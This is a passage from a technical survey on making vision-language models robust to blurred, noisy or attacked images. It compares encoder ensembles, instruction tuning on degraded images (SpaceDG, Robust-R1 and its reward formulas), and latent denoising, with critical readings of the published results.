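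The corruption tables in the 2026 follow-up contain the same 225 figures as the 2025 tables, to two decimals. They come from a single experiment, so the follow-up doesn't independently confirm these results. The column labelled as the 632-million-parameter encoder in 2025 is labelled in 2026 as a CLIP-sized encoder without the ImageNet stage, so at least one label must be wrong. The two sets of tables therefore provide no reliable corruption results for the encoders with the best scores on clean images, which are the ones a developer would most want to use.

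The same study also tested LLaVA on VizWiz, which contains questions that blind people asked about pictures they took themselves, many of them blurred or badly framed. LLaVA scored 43.7 with FARE and 43.6 with CLIP, although FARE was 8 points behind CLIP on VQAv2. The attack-resistant encoder may therefore lose less accuracy on poor photographs. But each score comes from only 500 images, and the correct answer to many VizWiz questions is that the picture doesn't show enough, which a weaker model may get right without seeing better.

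Tang and colleagues report a much worse result for adversarially trained encoders in *Robust-R1*. On Li and colleagues' R-Bench, models with these encoders scored between 0.18 and 0.37, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B, without Tang and colleagues' own training method, scored 0.48. This comparison does not isolate the encoder, because the language models differ too. LLaVA-1.5, the model these encoders are usually used in, dates from 2023 and uses the language model Vicuna, while Qwen2.5-VL is a later design with different training data. Part of the gap may also reflect answer style, which affects R-Bench's judge-scored tasks. The comparison lacks a control using the same LLaVA with its original CLIP encoder, so the figures are useful for choosing between finished models but not between encoders.

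The choice of encoder also affects how well later training works. In the 2026 study, training LLaVA's projector and language model on attacked images failed with ordinary CLIP. The average caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the model still scored zero under the strongest attack. With a robust encoder, the same training lowered the clean caption score only from 96.1 to 92.1 and raised accuracy on questions under attack from 25.9 to 30.2 percent. The projector and language model can learn little from vectors that an attack has heavily distorted. Blur and noise distort CLIP's vectors much less, so instruction tuning on ordinary degraded images need not fail in the same way.

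### Joining features from several encoders

Developers usually combine encoders to capture more visual detail, and they pick encoders trained in different ways. SigLIP learns from captions, as CLIP does, but computes its loss separately for each image-caption pair. DINO trains without captions, so it can keep visual detail that captions leave out, although CLIP was better at reading text in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

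Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the vectors that two encoders produce for the same patch i. The simplest way to combine them is to join them end to end and give the projector P the longer vector:

hᵢ = P([aᵢ ; bᵢ]).

With concatenation by channel, the language model still receives one token per patch, but the vectors from both encoders must be on the same grid, so a developer often has to resize one set. Resizing can blur the location of a small object such as a distant traffic light.

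Concatenation by sequence keeps the vectors separate. Each encoder has its own projector, and the language model receives all the tokens from both A and B. The two grids can differ, and the language model can use different tokens for different questions, but the input is longer.

A learned gate mixes the two vectors in proportions that depend on their content:

gᵢ = sigmoid(W[aᵢ ; bᵢ]), hᵢ = gᵢ · P_A(aᵢ) + (1 − gᵢ) · P_B(bᵢ).

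If gᵢ is 0.9, the token for patch i comes mostly from encoder A. The gate could help with degraded images by learning to favor whichever encoder copes better with the damage in each patch, but only if its training includes damaged patches.

The table shows the cost for two encoders with CLIP's vector length of 1,024 and LLaVA-1.5's grid of 576 patches.

| Method | Vector length per patch at the projector | Image tokens |
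|---|---|---|
| One encoder | 1,024 | 576 |
| By channel | 2,048 | 576 |
| By sequence | 1,024, in two projectors | 1,152 |
| Gate | 1,024, in two projectors | 576 |

With a question of 60 tokens, concatenating two encoders' outputs by sequence lengthens the language model's input from 636 tokens to 1,212. Most of the model's computation grows in proportion, by a factor of 1.9, but the number of comparisons between tokens grows by a factor of 3.6. A third encoder would bring the input to 1,788 tokens.

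All three methods also have to run the extra encoder. A transformer's compute per patch is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, so adding the billion-parameter robust encoder to CLIP multiplies the compute for image encoding by about 4.3. On the same 576 patches, the two encoders together still need only about 19 percent as much compute as a 7-billion-parameter language model, compared with 4 percent for CLIP alone. With large language models, the extra tokens therefore add more compute than the extra encoder.

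### Ensembles under attack

Malik and colleagues combined pairs of encoders in LLaVA, each with its own projector, and attacked the whole model. The attacker knew all its weights and could move each pixel by up to 4/255. These are the COCO caption scores:

| Encoders | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.5 | 12.4 |
| FARE | 117.9 | 61.1 |
| Large robust encoder, 1 billion | 110.4 | 93.2 |
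| Large robust encoder + CLIP | 125.9 | 18.1 |
| Large robust encoder + FARE | 116.8 | 64.8 |
| Both large robust encoders | 108.9 | 94.4 |

The problem is clearest when the robust encoder is paired with CLIP. Under attack, the robust encoder alone keeps 84 percent of its clean score, CLIP alone keeps 10 percent, and the pair keeps 14 percent. The two encoders' scores under attack are 81 points apart, and the pair scores fewer than 6 points above CLIP. Malik and colleagues conclude that an ensemble is about as robust as its weakest member. The same pattern appears with the 632-million-parameter encoder and on question answering.

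They attribute this to the attacker's ability to concentrate on the fragile encoder. The robust encoder's tokens still represent the image almost correctly, but the language model also receives CLIP's tokens, which now represent something else, and it was not trained to ignore them.

The clean scores suggest a second explanation. The pair scores 125.9 on clean images, close to CLIP's 126.5, so it behaves like CLIP with and without an attack. Training on clean images probably taught the language model to rely on CLIP's tokens because they are more informative. In every mixed pair that Malik and colleagues tested, the more fragile encoder was also better on clean images, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations. Testing them separately would require a pair whose robust encoder is at least as good on clean images. The 2026 study's best encoders come close enough to CLIP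 to make that possible.

### From attacks to noise and blur

The explanations have different implications for ordinary degradation. If the finding arises only because the attacker targets the weakest encoder, it should not carry over to blur or fog, which aren't aimed at any encoder. If the language model follows the encoder that is better on clean images, an ensemble will cope with degradation about as well as that encoder does on its own.

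A simple calculation shows what a second encoder could add at best. Suppose each encoder estimates the redness of a traffic light from a noisy photograph, with typical errors s₁ and s₂ that have a correlation of ρ. If the model gives the first estimate a weight of w and the second 1 − w, the average squared error is

w²s₁² + (1 − w)²s₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρs₁s₂.

With s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 2, the better encoder alone has a squared error of 1 and the worse one 4. If their errors are independent, equal weights give 1.25, while putting a weight of 0.8 on the better encoder gives the minimum, 0.8, which is lower than either encoder alone. If the errors have a correlation ρ of 0.5, equal weights give 1.75, and the best choice is to ignore the second encoder. In both cases, equal weights keep the squared error well below the worse encoder's 4. But an attack could push the second encoder's error, before squaring,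 to 20, and equal weights would pass on half of that.

Two encoders that receive the same damaged image are unlikely to make independent errors. If noise has hidden an object, it has hidden it from both. Combining the encoders can help only when the evidence is still in the image and one encoder keeps it while the other discards it, which is more likely when they were trained very differently.

The corruption results for single encoders give a rough idea of how much combining them could help. If a perfect switch chose whichever of CLIP and the billion-parameter encoder had the smaller drop for each of the 15 corruption types, the average drop would fall from CLIP's 24.3 percent to 21.9 on COCO, and from 12.7 to 10.1 on VQAv2. This gain is small, and the billion-parameter encoder's lower clean score would reduce it further. A switch that chose separately for each image or patch could do better,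 and so could a different pair, such as CLIP and DINO.

Other evidence supports treating attacks and random noise as different problems. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* reports that adding random noise to clean images barely changed the scores of LLaVA with ordinary CLIP. On attacked images, the noise partly undid the attack, raising the similarity between the attacked image's features and the clean image's from 0.53 to 0.71. An attack depends on a precisely tuned pattern that random changes disrupt, so an ensemble's failure under attack is weak evidence that it will fail on noisy photographs.

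There is little evidence that ensembles help with noise and blur. Malik and colleagues tested their ensembles on attacks and on a benchmark for invented objects, but not on the 15 corruptions, and the 2026 study repeats those ensemble results. On the invented-objects benchmark, the pair with CLIP scored 86.28 and CLIP alone scored 86.27, which is again consistent with the model relying on CLIP.

A direct test would take little compute for a team that already has the models. The reduced version of the test in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* takes 5.1 hours for LLaVA on eight consumer graphics cards, so testing each encoder alone and then the pair would take about 15 hours. The comparison needs a single encoder with about as many parameters as the pair, because a bigger encoder might bring the same gain. The pair also needs two versions, one with its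 projectors or gate trained on clean images and one with them trained partly on degraded images. If only the second version beats CLIP, the benefit comes from learning when to rely on each encoder, and adding an encoder without that training would waste compute.

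## Instruction tuning on degraded images

A multimodal model can answer badly even when its image tokens are good, because its language model was trained mostly on clean photographs. Instruction tuning on degraded images fills this gap in training and needs only an existing instruction set and software that degrades images. Published experiments tune open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 10,000 to about a million examples.

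### The plain procedure

1. Take a finished multimodal model and a set of images with questions and answers.
2. Degrade some or all of the images and leave the questions and answers unchanged.
3. Choose which of the model's networks to update, and continue training.
4. Tune a second copy in the same way on the original images, as the matched baseline.

For an answer made of word pieces w₁ to w_N, the loss is

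L = −Σₙ log P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁, d(x), question),

where d(x) is the degraded copy of image x. For the junction photograph, the model receives the dark, noisy copy, the question about the traffic light and the target "red". If the image tokens still contain a reddish spot, training can strengthen the language model's use of it. If they don't, the example has one of the invalid labels described earlier.

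This loss does not use the clean photograph. Distillation gives the encoder a target for each of 576 patches, but here a single word may be the only supervision for the whole image. If the model answers incorrectly, the loss does not show whether the encoder failed to represent the lamp or the language model failed to use that information.

### What to freeze

If the developer freezes the encoder and the projector, a given photograph, clean or degraded, produces the same image tokens before and after tuning. The language model can learn to use these tokens better, for example by combining weak evidence from several patches or by relying on the position of the brightest lamp, but it can't recover anything the encoder has discarded.

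Updating only the projector takes less compute, but it can repair less of the damage. A projector that converts each patch vector separately may learn to undo a change that affects all patches alike, such as the shift that fog adds, but not to average noise over neighboring patches.

Updating the encoder is the only option that can recover evidence that is in the pixels but missing from the image tokens. As with distillation, the encoder may drift on clean images.

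Before tuning, a developer can check whether the encoder needs to change by training a small classifier on the frozen encoder's patch vectors for degraded images. The classifier predicts something simple, such as the color of an object. If it succeeds where the full model fails, the vectors still contain the needed information, and tuning only the language model may be enough.

Many developers avoid updating all the weights of a language model and use LoRA instead. It freezes each weight matrix W and trains a small correction,

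W′ = W + BA,

where B and A are thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. A correction of rank 16 has 131,072, which is 0.8 percent as many. LoRA saves memory and limits how far the model can move from its starting point.

*RobustVisRAG* compares several of these choices on questions about charts, slides and other documents. Chen started from the open model MiniCPM-V 2.6 and trained it on a mixture of clean pages and 362,110 degraded examples. The table gives accuracy in percent when the model receives the correct page. The last column uses different documents, which were printed and then photographed in poor conditions, so its figures can be compared with each other but not with those in other columns.

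| Training | Clean pages | Synthetic degradation | Poor photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4 | 51.5 | 62.7 |
| LoRA | 64.9 | 53.2 | 63.5 |
| All weights | 65.9 | 53.2 | 62.5 |
| With FARE's matching loss | 66.1 | 54.7 | 64.5 |
| Encoder only (*RobustVisRAG*) | 67.3 | 57.9 | 69.0 |

Plain tuning, whether with LoRA or of all weights, added about 1.7 points under synthetic degradation. It also raised scores on clean pages, by 1.5 points with LoRA and 2.5 points with full tuning. Full tuning therefore widened the gap between clean and degraded pages from 11.8 to 12.7 points, and it did not raise scores on the photographed pages. Chen warns that full tuning often makes a model overfit to particular distortions and forget earlier knowledge. The higher clean scores show no sign of forgetting on this task, although a test on other tasks might.

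The encoder-only method gained 6.4 points on both kinds of degraded page and cut the clean-to-synthetic gap to 9.5. It differs from plain tuning in its training signal as well as in the network it updates. It trains the encoder without answers, mainly by pulling the patch vectors of a degraded page toward those of the clean page, so it is closer to distillation. Tuning only the encoder on questions and answers would show how much of the gain comes from updating the encoder and how much from the denser training signal.

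### A large test with a matched baseline

The best-controlled experiment on plain tuning is *SpaceDG*, by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026). It uses spatial questions about indoor scenes, such as how far apart two objects are, how many chairs are visible, or how the camera moved between two pictures. They reconstructed real rooms in three dimensions and computed the answers from the geometry. They then generated nine kinds of degradation from the same reconstructions, so motion blur follows an actual camera path and haze thickens with the true distance. The training set has 971,090 questions from 584 scenes. The test set has 1,102 questions from 320 other scenes, with each question in one clean and nine degraded versions.

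The degradations are extreme, with JPEG quality between 2 and 5, compared with 20 for the "high" severity setting in *VLM-RobustBench*. The low-resolution images are shrunk to between 2 and 5 percent of their original scale. People scored 80.4 percent on clean images and 59.5 percent on degraded ones.

The table shows Qwen3-VL-8B, which Zhou and colleagues tuned for one pass through the data.

| Version | Clean (%) | Degraded (%) | Drop |
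|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 49.1 | 42.1 | 7.0 |
| Tuned with clean images | 73.1 | 64.8 | 8.3 |
| Tuned with degraded images | 73.2 | 66.1 | 7.1 |

Training on clean images raised the score on degraded images by 22.7 points, as the middle row shows. Training on degraded images added another 1.3 points, about a twentieth of the 24-point total. Most of the gain therefore came from practice on the questions, though comparing only the first and last rows would attribute all of it to the degraded images.

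That last gain is small and uneven, but it doesn't reduce accuracy on clean images. Relative to the matched baseline, accuracy rose by 3.2 points on overexposed images, 2.4 on out-of-focus images and 1.8 on motion blur, but fell by 0.6 on haze and 0.3 on low resolution. With one training run per version, differences under a point could easily be chance.

Tuning with degraded images removed about a seventh of the drop, which was 7.1 points compared with 8.3 for the copy tuned on clean images. The original model's drop was 7.0 points, but the clean-tuned copy is the proper baseline because better models have more points to lose. For InternVL3.5-8B, Zhou and colleagues report a similar rise, from 41.4 to 65.2 percent on degraded images, but give no results for a clean-tuned copy.

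Their tuned Qwen model also outscored people on degraded images, 66.1 percent to 59.5 percent. It may have done so without seeing more, because the training and test questions share the same templates and the same kind of room. A model could therefore learn typical distances and sizes and answer well from very little visual evidence. People had no such practice, and even on clean images they scored only 61.2 percent on questions that ask for a number. The original Qwen3-VL-8B scored 33.5 percent without any image. Testing the tuned model without images would show how much it had learned to guess.

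Tuning on degraded images did not lower the model's scores on two other tests of spatial reasoning, which use ordinary images. Its score rose from 31.1 to 31.3 on MMSI-Bench and from 29.4 to 37.0 on MindCube. Both tests are close to the training task, so they don't measure whether the model got worse at reading text or describing pictures, where training on many short spatial answers is more likely to do harm.

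### Robust-R1: answers that diagnose the image first

In Robust-R1, Tang and colleagues change both the images and the answers. They start from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, freeze the encoder and projector, and update every weight of the language model. The 10,000 training images come from their generator of chained degradations.

The model learns to write, in order, the types and strengths of the degradations, their effect on the image, a chain of reasoning about the scene, a conclusion and the answer. For the junction photograph, a target might begin with lens blur at 0.4, compression at 0.5, darkness at 0.7 and noise at 0.6. It might then describe how the darkness hides the traffic light's housing and the blur spreads the lamp, include the reasoning that a reddish glow sits where the top lamp should be, and finish with "red".

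GPT-4o wrote these texts in stages:

1. For the effect of the damage, it received the clean image, the degraded image, the record of degradations and the correct answer.
2. For the reasoning, it received the degraded image, the record, the text from stage 1 and the correct answer, with the instruction to reason as if the image were undamaged.
3. For the conclusion, it received the reasoning and the correct answer.
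4. It then shortened or lengthened the whole text according to the sum of the strengths.

The last stage follows from an observation about another model, Seed-1.5-VL, which needed longer reasoning to stay accurate as the damage grew.

In Stage 2, the target text may still describe details that the degraded image no longer shows, such as the color of the lamp, so invalid labels can occur throughout a whole paragraph.

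Supervised tuning on these texts uses a quarter of the training data. Reinforcement learning uses the rest.

### The two rewards

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers for each image and question. A reward function scores each answer, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

The first reward checks the diagnosis. Let the model name types with strengths sᵢ, and let the record contain types with true strengths tⱼ. As Tang and colleagues describe it, each correctly named type earns

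1 − |sᵢ − tⱼ|

and each wrong type costs 1. Suppose the model looks at the junction photograph and names darkness at 0.6, compression at 0.3 and motion blur at 0.5.

- Darkness is in the record at 0.7, so it earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.
- Compression is in the record at 0.5, so it earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
- Motion blur is not in the record, so it costs 1.

The total is 0.7. The model gets no penalty for missing the lens blur and the noise, but it forgoes what they would have earned. If it is right about a type with probability p and its typical error in strength is e, naming the type pays when

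p(1 − e) > 1 − p, or p > 1 / (2 − e).

With e = 0.2, the model should name a degradation whenever it is more than 56 percent sure.

The formula printed in the paper does something else:

r_deg = Σᵢ Σⱼ [ 1 − |sᵢ − tⱼ| if types i and j match, otherwise −1 ].

Taken literally, the formula compares every named type with every recorded type and subtracts 1 for each pair that differs. The example has 3 × 4 = 12 pairs, of which 2 match, so the reward would be 1.7 − 10 = −8.3. A perfect diagnosis of all four degradations would get 4 − 12 = −8, and naming nothing would get 0. This would train the model to name no degradations in any image with three or more. The training code probably follows the description instead, because Tang and colleagues found that the reward reduced errors in both type and strength. A reimplementation based on the paper should use one penalty per wrong type.

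The second reward keeps the text at a suitable length:

r_len = 1 − |L − L*| / L*,

where L is the length of the model's text and L* that of GPT-4o's. If the target has 120 word pieces and the model writes 90, it earns 1 − 30/120 = 0.75. The two rewards add up to 1.45.

GRPO then compares this total with the others in the group. If the four answers in a group earn 1.45, 1.05, 0.65 and −0.15, their mean is 0.75 and their standard deviation is 0.59. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives 1.18, 0.51, −0.17 and −1.52. Training pushes hardest toward the first answer and away from the last.

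Neither reward depends on whether the model answered the question correctly, so any gain in accuracy from this stage has to come indirectly, through a better diagnosis. By contrast, Hao and colleagues give the correctness of the answer three quarters of the weight in their reward.

### What the ablation shows

The table gives the R-Bench scores from Tang and colleagues' ablation, which removes one part of the method at a time. Each task's score is averaged over the three degradation strengths.

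| Version | Multiple choice | Open questions | Captions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.606 | 0.488 | 0.360 | 0.4845 |
| Tuned without reasoning | 0.575 | 0.489 | 0.278 | 0.4471 |
| Supervised stage only | 0.596 | 0.488 | 0.382 | 0.4886 |
| Without the diagnosis reward | 0.618 | 0.495 | 0.350 | 0.4880 |
| Without the length reward | 0.633 | 0.489 | 0.351 | 0.4907 |
| Full method | 0.634 | 0.493 | 0.378 | 0.5017 |

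Plain tuning lowered the model's overall score from 0.4845 to 0.4471. About three quarters of that loss comes from captions, while the score on open questions did not change. The training questions have short answers, so the tuned model may have learned to write shorter captions, which R-Bench's caption judge scores lower.

Answer style explains the multiple-choice results less well. At the lowest strength, the plainly tuned model's score rose slightly, from 0.641 to 0.659. At the highest strength, its score fell from 0.573 to 0.476, or 16 fewer correct answers out of about 164, which is consistent with the problem of invalid labels. Tang and colleagues conclude that adaptation without explicit reasoning fails under severe degradation.

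Tuning can weaken reasoning even without degraded images. *Mitigating the Reasoning Tax in Vision-Language Fine-Tuning with Input-Adaptive Depth Aggregation* (2026) reports that standard LoRA tuning lowered a model's average on reasoning benchmarks from 57.3 to 52.2. Letting the model access the representations in its earlier layers again raised the average to 58.7, so at least some of the loss came from the way tuning changed the network. The Robust-R1 ablation has no model tuned on clean images with short answers, so the fall to 0.4471 is stronger evidence against tuning a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,000 short answers than against using degraded images. The SpaceDG model, which was tuned on far more data and tested on questions that match its training questions, shows no such fall.

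The full method gains 0.017 over the starting model, and a little over half of that comes from multiple choice. At the highest strength, it scores 0.610, or about 100 correct answers, six more than the starting model. Removing either reward brings the overall score back to within 0.002 of the supervised stage. Differences of about 0.01, with only one figure per version, are too small to show how the two rewards interact, though they may work only together.

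### Higher scores, similar drops

The Robust-R1 results on R-Bench cover only degraded images. To measure how much degradation lowers scores, Tang and colleagues degraded the images in three other benchmarks at three intensities. MMMB is a multilingual multiple-choice test, and MMStar has 1,500 questions that require the image. The table shows scores, in percent, on clean images and at the strongest degradation.

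| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Drop | Robust-R1 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMB | 80.60 → 74.50 | 6.10 | 81.41 → 75.35 | 6.06 |
| MMStar | 54.73 → 48.66 | 6.07 | 56.86 → 49.53 | 7.33 |
| RealWorldQA | 65.22 → 60.65 | 4.57 | 67.71 → 63.26 | 4.45 |

Robust-R1 scores higher than its base model in every cell, but it loses about as much to degradation. On MMMB, the two models' drops differ by 0.04 points. On RealWorldQA, they differ by 0.12 points, which is a single question. On MMStar, the drop grew by 1.26 points, because training added 2.13 points on clean images and only 0.87 on the most degraded ones. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the method gained 1.8 points on clean images and 1.4 at the strongest intensity.

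Tang and colleagues' own figures do not support their claim that Robust-R1's score drops markedly less than that of every baseline. Gemma3-4B loses only 1.9 points on MMMB and 2.6 on each of the other two benchmarks, but it starts from much lower scores, so a developer would still choose Robust-R1.

On these benchmarks, nearly all of the benefit on badly degraded images seems to come from the supervised stage, which uses 2,500 examples with written reasoning. At the strongest intensity, the model averaged 62.8 percent after that stage alone, compared with 61.3 for the starting model and 62.7 for the full method. Its average drop was 5.3 points, compared with 5.6 for the starting model and 5.9 for the full method. Reinforcement learning added about 0.6 points on clean images but nothing at the strongest intensity.

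The training still improved a small model on three general benchmarks, with a modest dataset and without lowering its scores on clean images. But most of the gain appeared on clean and degraded images alike, which reasoning practice on clean images might also achieve.

### Whether naming the damage helps

Robust-R1 is based on the idea that a model that recognizes image damage can compensate for it. Zhou and colleagues tested part of this idea without training by adding the type of degradation and its numerical settings to the question. Five general-purpose models gained between 0.6 and 1.4 points on average. Four models already tuned for spatial or robotic tasks gained nothing or lost up to 0.5 points, and the score of Zhou and colleagues' own tuned model did not change. They suggest that such tuning teaches a model to ignore image quality, so a description of the damage would not help it.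 A weakness of the test is that few models can connect an exposure of 0.003 to 0.005 with how an image looks.

Zhou and colleagues also asked Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite to identify the degradation on its own and then reason step by step, which is close to the Robust-R1 format. Its score on degraded images fell from 48.8 to 47.0 percent. Misdiagnosis is not the main reason, since the model identified the type correctly in about 83 percent of cases on average. It was right at least 96 percent of the time for blur, darkness and compression, but only 20 percent of the time for haze. Identifying a degradation, however, does not recover the details it hides. In some of the errors that Zhou and colleagues examined, the model wrote that it could hardly see anything and then gave a confident answer anyway.

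Hao and colleagues found the same lack of benefit with Bagel. A version that reasoned only in text averaged 60.02 at the highest severity, against 60.15 for the original model. The average conceals large changes in both directions:

| Benchmark | Bagel | Text-only reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP | 65.66 | 70.33 | +4.67 |
| MM-Vet | 45.09 | 48.30 | +3.21 |
| MMStar | 55.53 | 56.93 | +1.40 |
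| R-Bench, degraded half | 61.64 | 62.82 | +1.18 |
| CV-Bench | 64.81 | 64.18 | −0.63 |
| MMBench | 67.88 | 63.62 | −4.26 |
| RealWorldQA | 58.43 | 53.98 | −4.45 |

On RealWorldQA, text reasoning lowered Bagel's score by 4.5 points, while Robust-R1 scored 2.6 points higher than its own starting model at the strongest intensity of degradation. The effect of text reasoning on degraded images therefore depends on the model, how it learned to reason and the questions. Hao and colleagues conclude that language alone cannot recover the visual detail that degradation destroys, but their averages do not show whether reasoning helped with weak evidence that survived.

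*Robust-U1*, the next paper from Tang's group, similarly argues that text cannot represent pixel-level detail, and it includes an example in which Robust-R1 fails. Asked which way the vehicle ahead was traveling, Robust-R1 listed compression at 0.44 and darkness at 0.6, then blamed a change in sharpness that it had not listed. It concluded that the vehicle was going straight, but the vehicle was heading left. The written diagnosis was plausible but did not help, because the model treated its failure to detect a turn as evidence that there was none.

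Few studies have tuned multimodal models on degraded images with enough controls to give conclusive results. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* includes no tuning experiment. A follow-up by the same lead author, *Revisiting Visual Corruptions in LVLMs* (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, 2026), presents a method that changes how a model chooses its words during use and requires no training.

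The missing experiment is small by the field's standards. Researchers would tune four copies of the same model on the same questions, using clean or degraded images with or without written reasoning, and test each copy on both kinds of image. They could also tune a fifth copy on degraded images with reasoning that never mentions the damage. If this copy matched Robust-R1, diagnosing the damage would be unnecessary, and developers could drop the degradation labels and the reward that depends on them.

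## Extra training signals about image content

Instruction tuning trains the language model only to predict the words of the answer, so nothing in the training encourages it to preserve information in the image tokens that doesn't help with that prediction. Two recent methods add information about the image to the training without degrading the input images. Latent denoising corrupts some of the image tokens inside the model and trains the language model to reconstruct them. Self-captioning adds a written description of the image to the question.

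### What the language model discards

Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models*, compared the image tokens in each layer of LLaVA's language model with the CLIP vectors they came from. The similarity fell sharply after the first few layers and stayed low, apart from a slight recovery in the middle. They added a loss that pulls the tokens at layer 16 of 32 toward the original CLIP vectors. Accuracy rose from 40.1 to 44.5 percent on What's Up, a test of spatial relations. On MMVP, which targets details that CLIP tends to miss, it rose only from 28.2 to 29.3 percent, because the CLIP target lacks those details too. With DINOv2 vectors as the target, accuracy was 48.6 percent on What's Up and 33.3 percent on MMVP.

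These are results on clean images. Latent denoising uses the same idea but makes the language model's task harder.

### Latent denoising step by step

In *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, Parikh, Fein-Ashley and colleagues (2026) keep the image encoder frozen and train the projector and the language model. For each training image:

1. The encoder and the projector turn the clean photograph into image tokens z₁, z₂ and so on. The encoder's own vectors, y₁, y₂ and so on, serve as the recovery targets.
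2. The encoder's attention gives each patch a saliency score, a measure of how much the patch contributes to the encoder's view of the whole image.
3. The method draws 10 percent of the tokens for noise, favoring salient patches, and 2 percent for masking, favoring the others. With 576 tokens, that makes 57 noised and 11 masked.
4. The language model processes the altered tokens together with the question and learns to answer as usual.
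5. At layer 16, a small added network tries to recover the encoder's clean vector for each of the 68 altered tokens.

The altered token is

z̃ᵢ = (1 − τᵢ)zᵢ + τᵢεᵢ if the token is noised, and a learned placeholder vector if it is masked.

Here εᵢ is standard normal noise and τᵢ is a random strength between 0 and 0.15. With a strength of 0.1 and noise of −0.5, a value of 0.8 in the token becomes 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.67. The method also adds a learned vector that encodes roughly how strong the noise is, for the language model to use.

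Salient patches get the milder treatment because a token can draw only on the tokens before it. If the method masked the middle of a car, the patches to the right and below could not help rebuild it. The drawback is that a small object, such as a distant traffic light, may get a low saliency score and so be more likely to be masked, although only one token in fifty is masked at a time.

The main added loss is the squared distance between the recovered vector ŷᵢ and the clean one, after scaling both to length 1:

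L(rec) = (1/|C|) Σᵢ ‖ŷᵢ/‖ŷᵢ‖ − yᵢ/‖yᵢ‖‖²,

where C is the set of altered tokens. A relational loss asks the recovered vectors to be as similar to one another as the clean ones are, so that two patches of road stay alike. A contrastive loss asks each recovered vector to be closer to its own target than to those of the other altered patches. The total is

L = L(language) + 0.1 · L(rec) + 0.025 · L(relational) + 0.025 · L(contrastive).

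The alterations and the added losses grow from zero during the first 5 percent of training and fade back to zero over the last 20 percent. After training, the developer removes the added network, and the model runs as before with no extra computation.

Parikh and colleagues got better results with the loss at layer 16 than at layer 8 or layer 32. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) is consistent with this result, at least for outlining objects, since the information useful for that task builds up over the first two-thirds of the language model and then drops steeply. Bhutani and colleagues found that in LLaVA-1.5 the answer has mostly stopped depending on the image tokens by about layer 10, but a loss at layer 16 also trains every layer below it, including those from which the question's tokens read the image.

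### Results on clean and degraded images

Parikh and colleagues applied the method to three models and compared each with a matched baseline. On clean images, it raised 15 of 18 benchmark scores for LLaVA-1.5 with CLIP, all 18 for LLaVA-1.5 with SigLIP, and 17 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The losses were small. LLaVA with CLIP lost 0.3 points on a science test, and both it and Qwen lost about 1 to 2 percent on MME, a test of yes-or-no questions.

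They then degraded the images of 11 benchmarks with corruptions from the four ImageNet-C families (noise, blur, weather and digital). Training had altered only tokens, so it included none of these corruptions. At severity 5, the method beat its baseline on every benchmark, with every corruption family and in all three models.

The table averages ten of the benchmarks over the four families, leaving out MME because it uses a different scale. All figures are in points.

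| Model | Gain on clean images | Gain at severity 5 | Drop, baseline | Drop, latent denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 with CLIP | 0.9 | 2.3 | 6.1 | 4.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with SigLIP | 2.4 | 2.6 | 7.2 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.8 | 3.0 | 19.9 | 18.8 |

For LLaVA with CLIP, more than half of the gain at severity 5 comes from a smaller drop between clean and degraded images. On GQA, a set of questions about objects and their relations, noise lowers the baseline's score by 4.5 points (61.9 to 57.4) and the trained model's by 3.1 (63.5 to 60.4). With SigLIP, almost all of the gain also appears on clean images. The drop grew in 12 of the SigLIP model's 40 combinations of benchmark and degradation, including all four for TextVQA and all four for MMBench. Under noise, its drop on TextVQA rose from 13.7 to 15.5 points.

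An experiment by Yoon and colleagues suggests a reason. They randomly shuffled the image tokens and asked 788 spatial questions. With a SigLIP encoder, shuffling reduced the ordinary model's correct answers from 374 to 353, and those of the model trained with their added loss from 436 to 353. A model that relies more on the image loses more accuracy when the image is degraded. The larger drop is then a side effect of using clean images better, and developers still have reason to prefer the trained model.

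The method improves robustness least on reading text. Under noise, the Qwen baseline loses 47.7 points on TextVQA (81.8 to 34.1) and the trained model loses 47.2 (83.7 to 36.5). On OCRBench, which also tests text reading, blur lowers the baseline from 82.3 to 19.9 and the trained model from 84.2 to 22.3. The trained model's lead of about 2 points matters little in practice when neither model can read text reliably.

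Some other scores hardly depend on the image. On MMMU's exam questions, the trained LLaVA with CLIP scores 36.2 on clean images and 37.3 under the strongest noise. Noise cannot make a diagram clearer, so part of this model's score must come from the question alone or from chance, and a gain on MMMU is weak evidence of better vision.

### Where the gain comes from

The ablations do not show which part of the method produces the gain. Parikh and colleagues ran them only on clean images, using LoRA on LLaVA with CLIP. Over the same ten benchmarks, the full method gained 0.8 points on average. The main recovery loss alone gained nothing, and the versions with two of the three losses, or with randomly chosen tokens, ended 0.2 to 0.5 points below the baseline. The parts may only work together, but the 0.8-point gain could also come from a lucky run, and the tables give only one figure per version.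 The agreement across three models and many degraded test sets is better evidence that the method works than the ablations are.

Two comparisons are missing. The first is a model trained to match the clean encoder vectors without any altered tokens, which would show whether the denoising matters at all. Yoon and colleagues also raised scores on clean images without denoising, but they did not test on degraded images. The second is a comparison of the ablated versions at severity 5, which would show which loss makes the model more robust, as opposed to better in general.

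### Self-captioning: putting the picture into words

Ryan, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning*, start from the way people build instruction sets. Most questions are written so that only the image can answer them, which forces the model to look but gives it no practice in checking the image against the text. They describe the information that the image and the text carry about the answer as a sum:

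I(image, text; answer) = R + U(image) + U(text) + S.

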